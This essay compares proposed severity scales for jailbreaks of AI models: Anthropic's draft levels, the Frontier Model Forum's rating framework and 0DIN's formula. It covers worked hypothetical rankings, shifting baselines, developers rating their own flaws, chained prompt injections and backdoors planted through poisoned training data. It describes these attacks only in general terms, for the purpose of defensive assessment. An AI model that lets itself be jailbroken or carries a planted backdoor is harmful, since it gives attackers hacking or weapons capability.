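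Breadth measures how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Anthropic counts breadth partly because real attacks have several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to help with all of them.

Ease of weaponization (Anthropic's term) covers the effort needed to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low, while one that works on the first or second try scores high. The success rate therefore counts toward this rating. Skill here means skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking. A jailbreak could take an experienced prompter several days and still give expert hackers a capability they had never had.

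Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. It is highest for a public technique, and zero for one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret. A jailbreak therefore gets a lower rating if the researcher reports it privately than if they post it online. This accurately reflects the immediate danger, but it could lead the developer to give the least attention to the researchers who behaved best. The assessor should raise the score at once if the technique leaks.

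The four scores add up to an initial level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

The total score does not always determine the final level. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and records CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is. In other cases, the assessor may raise the initial level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: a single answer is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, the developer has no fix available soon, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other unfixed findings.

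### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, if a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been well above zero. The assessor would then have scored the other three axes.

If the technique could find only Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, and its total might have been modest even though Log4Shell was one of the most damaging software flaws of the decade. The rule that lets assessors raise a level is meant for such cases. One of Anthropic's examples is a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the technique that found it is narrow or unreliable.

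Today the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain, so the assessor would stop and record CJS-0. The model would have behaved the same way both times, and the rating would have fallen only because other tools could now do as much.

A CJS level describes what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's options on the day of the assessment, so it means little without a date. A CVSS base score doesn't depend on the date in this way. Heartbleed still has a base score of 7.5, although scanners have been able to find it since 2014, because the score describes what an attacker can do to a vulnerable server.

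### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework is also limited to hacking. According to Tom's Hardware, version 1.0 has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable at hacking as the model without its safeguards |
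| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of hacking |
| Ease of deployment | Knowledgeable people must steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

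An assessor adds the severity and likelihood scores to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a ceiling and a floor for the other scores. Otherwise, a jailbreak that added nothing to existing tools could score 9 of the 12 possible points for being broad, easy and public, while one that gave attackers the full abilities of an unprotected model could score only 3 because it was narrow, difficult and obscure.

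The lowest and highest scores on the capability-gain component use different comparisons. Zero means no better than other tools, while 3 means about as good as the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that completely disables a weak model's safeguards fits both descriptions. Zero is the more natural score, because a score of 3 makes sense only if the comparison with other tools comes first. Anthropic's draft avoids the problem by defining its top score by the quality of the help.

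Tom's Hardware notes that the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft and that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but it found no confirmation that the company helped write the framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale in the meantime. Kumari reports that the Forum will also test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks.

### Two jailbreaks in opposite orders

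Different scales can rank the same jailbreaks in opposite orders. Consider a hypothetical jailbreak that works on eight of ten models, including at least one from each of five vendors. It gets good answers on four of five hacking tasks, such as flooding a website with traffic, but free tools do all four equally well.

The other, the flaw-finding jailbreak, works only on one company's newest model and only for finding security flaws in software, but it finds flaws that no other tool can. The answers from both average 90 per cent for quality. 0DIN's standard tests don't include hacking, so the table applies 0DIN's formula to the five hacking tasks instead. The Forum scores are also invented, but follow the Forum's definitions.

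| | Everyday jailbreak | Flaw-finding jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0DIN's formula | 8.8 | 3.35 |
| Anthropic's draft | CJS-0, because the gain is zero | Above CJS-0 |
| Forum: gain, scope, deployment, discovery | 0, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 1, 1, 0 |
| Forum: plain total | 9 | 5 |
| Forum: after applying the floor and ceiling | Lowest | Higher |

The Forum's plain total and 0DIN's formula both rank the everyday jailbreak first. The order reverses only when capability gain gets special treatment. The rule for combining the scores therefore matters as much as the questions, and the Forum should expect commenters to argue about it.

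The two rankings are useful for different decisions. A coordinator deciding whom to warn needs to know that the everyday jailbreak works on five companies' models. A security team with one engineer free should start with the flaw-finding jailbreak. Neither the Anthropic draft nor the Forum's framework has a component for the number of companies affected, which is surprising in the Forum's case because its members exchange warnings.

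Adding reach to the total would bring back some of the problems of 0DIN's formula. Reporting reach separately, with a rating for each affected model, would be better. The same technique might unlock something new on the most capable model and nothing of value on an older one, so a single rating for the technique would be wrong for at least one of them.

### The moving baseline

A developer could take advantage of a moving baseline by delaying the fix for a jailbreak. If it waited long enough, public tools might catch up with what the jailbreak made possible, the rating would fall to zero and the fix would no longer seem urgent. But the weakness would remain, and when the developer released a more capable model with the same gap in its refusal training, the old technique might unlock capabilities the earlier model lacked.

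Part of the answer to this objection is that engineers have limited time, and blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere does little to protect anyone. The Forum also says developers should still handle a jailbreak rated zero under their usual policies. But the rating should be temporary, so a developer should keep the old prompts, run them on each new model and rate any that work again. 0DIN already publishes some disclosed jailbreaks as tests for this purpose, and Thal says its commercial scanner uses more than 450 such probes.

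Deciding what belongs in the baseline is harder. In the Forum's example of flooding a website, Tom's Hardware counts other models with fewer safeguards among the attacker's alternatives. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* shows that some frontier models are far easier to jailbreak than others. If help from a poorly protected model counts as already available, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity rating of jailbreaks of other companies' models.

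The reasoning can also become circular. Suppose the same new jailbreak works on two companies' equally capable models. Each company could say that the jailbreak of its own model adds nothing because attackers can get the same help from the other's. Both would score the jailbreak at zero, even though it had just given attackers a new ability. An assessor could avoid this by asking what attackers could still do if the technique stopped working on every model at once. Under that test, the jailbreak gets a high score on both models until both are fixed.

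0DIN doesn't accept jailbreaks that work only on models from xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because it has found those models too willing to break content rules. This keeps easy finds out of a bounty programme, but it would be a poor rule for a safety scale, because a jailbreak can be just as useful to a criminal when the model is easy to fool.

In June 2025, before it wrote its framework, the Frontier Model Forum described the general difficulty, which it called the "baselining challenge", as an open question that common industry practices might help to resolve (*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, 2025). A shared list of comparison tools and models, updated every few months, would be a start. Assessors could still disagree about a jailbreak, but they would be comparing it against the same tools and models.

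### Developers grading themselves

A company that rates a jailbreak of its own model has reasons to choose a low number. A high rating may mean urgent work, bad publicity or a call from the government. Resilient Cyber expects outsiders to distrust a severity scale owned by AI developers, which it compares to one that software vendors maintain for their own products.

In the Fable 5 case, for example, Anthropic published its draft severity scale a few weeks after the government had restricted the model. An assessor using the draft would probably have scored the capability gain at zero and stopped at CJS-0, because less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. That may well be the right result, but officials would have had little reason to accept it from a scale that one side of the dispute had written.

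The rule against lowering a level prevents a manager from overruling an awkward result once an assessor has added up the scores. But the assessor can still give a zero for capability gain, the score that needs the most judgement.

Outsiders may not be neutral either. 0DIN sells a scanner that uses its scoring system. Resilient Cyber's author wants the work to join existing efforts at independent organisations, and thinks OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) would be the most natural fit. He acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project. Its other founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, MITRE, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so developers would have a say in the scale but would not own it.

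The leading companies seem to be moving towards more control of their own standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the companies also rate their own jailbreaks under that body's standards, outsiders will have no independent check on the standards or the ratings.

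Developers have to take part in rating severity because they know their safeguards best and can run tests nobody else can. A sensible compromise is for them to propose a rating and for someone else to check it. Written definitions make that check possible. For example, if a developer says that three public tools can do what the jailbroken model did, a government tester who has the prompt can run those tools to check the claim.

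In its planned tests, the Forum could give the same 20 jailbreaks to developers, outside testers and government specialists, and have each group rate their severity separately. If one group rated a jailbreak critical and another rated it low, the definitions would need more work. The Forum could publish the rate of agreement without revealing anything useful to attackers.

### Small gains that add up

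A scale that rates findings one at a time can miss the danger they pose in combination. For example, CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that seemed useless to attackers until CAISI's testers combined them with a prompt injection.

Anthropic's draft lets an assessor raise the severity level of a jailbreak that combines with others. Read literally, though, the draft has the assessor stop before applying this rule if the jailbreak gives no capability gain of its own. Two jailbreaks could therefore each score zero even if together they took an attacker through a whole break-in. Anthropic could fix this by having assessors check for combinations before they stop.

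Small gains also add up across many users. A jailbreak that saves a criminal one hour per attack would barely count as a capability gain for an expert, but it would save a thousand criminals a great deal of work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. The scores for ease of deployment and discovery partly capture this effect, since people are most likely to share a jailbreak that is simple and public, but the ceiling on the total limits how much those scores can count.

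There is still a case for keeping the ceiling, because nearly every jailbreak would become urgent if assessors could raise a rating whenever they imagined a combination or a large number of users. A developer can instead handle minor jailbreaks as a group by tracking how many remain open and what they unlock together. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, 25 open low-rated jailbreaks would be as serious as one rated high, but a team that always worked from the top of the list would never reach them.

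### What a severity score leaves out

The ratings also don't account for where a company has installed the model. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot would get the same score as the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber wants future versions to account for what the model can reach, what it can do without approval and what would follow if someone misused it. The developer often can't know these things, so the customer has to do some of the assessment. Resilient Cyber points out that most organisations never adjusted CVSS scores for their own systems.

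Experience in software security suggests caution about relying on a single severity score. Resilient Cyber cites research in which using CVSS severity alone to choose which flaws to fix worked no better than choosing at random. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has replaced federal repair rules based on CVSS with a decision method that considers more than severity. Many security teams also consult the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days.

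A similar forecast for jailbreaks would need records of how often people try each technique, which only the companies that host the models have. The Forum's members could pool their counts without exchanging users' conversations. Until they do, the ease-of-discovery score has to substitute for evidence about what attackers are doing.

### Biology and poisoned data

The two scales that measure capability gain don't cover biological weapons, although these are among the Frontier Model Forum's chief concerns. In September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* listed several briefs on biological safety, including ones on risk thresholds and ways to reduce misuse, but no rating for biological jailbreaks.

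Hacking is a good place to start because an assessor can give the same code to a jailbroken model and a public scanner, then compare what they find within hours. Nobody can safely test two sets of instructions for a pathogen by following them, so specialists have to judge the text, and their written comparison could itself help someone build a weapon. What an attacker gains in biology may also stay useful for longer. Once software makers patch a flaw such as Log4Shell, knowing about it becomes less useful each year, but people have no equivalent protection against most pathogens.

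0DIN's scale does include tests for anthrax and a nerve agent. These check an answer against known steps, so they measure how complete it is, not how much it adds to what a determined person could already find. They could also give a low score to a working method that the test's designers hadn't expected. Gray Swan publishes results on chemical and biological misuse for 54 models, but it rates each model's safeguards as a whole. A developer with one newly reported jailbreak would still need a specialist to judge its severity.

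The Forum could write a separate scale for biological jailbreaks with the same level names, but it should not assume that "high" means the same on both. A hacking jailbreak rated "high" might lead to an expensive break-in, while a biological one with the same rating might contribute to an epidemic. Officials who used one threshold for both scales would respond too strongly to hacking jailbreaks or too weakly to biological ones.

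Poisoned data fits even less well, because someone who plants a backdoor may want to control other people's agents rather than get help from the model. CVSS criteria, such as whether an attacker can read or alter a victim's data, are closer to what an assessor needs. AIVSS, now at version 0.8, covers both data poisoning and jailbreaks, though its initial focus is the risks of AI agents.

Anyone using such a scale would also have to rate severity with facts missing. The severity of a poisoned public dataset, like the invented Tidewater archive, depends on which companies trained on it, whether the backdoor survived later training and what their models are allowed to do. An assessor would know almost none of this when the first report arrived. They could give a range, from low (if no deployed model had used the data) to critical (if a widely used agent had), and narrow it as developers searched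 their records.
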